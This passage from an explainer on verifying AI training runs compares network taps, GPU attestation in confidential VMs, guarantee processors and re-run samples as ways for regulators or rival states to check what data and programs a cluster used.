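The gateway paper suggests two solutions. The tap can sit where the data center has already decrypted the traffic, or it can hash the encrypted traffic while the prover stores the session keys. In the second case, a guarded facility can decrypt a sample after the session ends, when nobody can use the old keys to interfere with training.

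Neither solution transfers easily to the link between a CVM and a GPU. Data on that link is never decrypted outside the protected hardware, and NVIDIA's software would have to release its session keys afterwards. The prover should also commit to each key in advance, because with AES-GCM, the encryption method NVIDIA uses, someone who chooses the keys can construct an encrypted message that decrypts to different content under two keys.

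Baker and colleagues write that tapping every connection between AI chips inside the cluster would require redesigning proprietary hardware that carries terabytes per second. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less of the traffic. No one has yet solved the problem of using the copied traffic to work out which program the cluster ran.

### Using both kinds of evidence

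Attestation identifies the data and the program that used it more precisely than taps do, and the hardware is already on sale. But taps work with existing chips, and they require only a few simple devices, which each side can get from suppliers it trusts.

If the corpus sits on separate storage servers, a tap on the cable to the training servers could hash the records as they pass, and the verifier could compare the tap's hash with the loader's. The data record doesn't depend on encrypting this traffic, because the loader detects any change when it hashes the data inside the CVM. A coerced vendor could still forge the loader's record, but the forgery would have to match the data that crossed the cable. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the training servers have no other source of data, such as a hidden disk.

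Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a closer combination, in which a separate "guarantee processor" on the device makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done. Like a dedicated security module, it would let engineers design the security hardware separately from the AI chip, but it would still need a supply chain that both states accept.

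Re-running samples raises the same issue, because it works best on the prover's type of chip. For cases where the verifier doesn't trust that chip, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. The verifier could also simulate the chip in software, but one expert estimated that simulation takes about 10,000 times as much computation and is practical only for very small tests.

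A domestic regulator could start with attestation and add taps where a laboratory makes its own chips. Two rival states would do better to start with taps, guards and re-run samples. Cankaya wants a system that the states could install within weeks or months, whereas new AI hardware takes years. They could then add better security features as they replace their chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded, open research program on verification hardware, which could develop both the taps and the chip security features.
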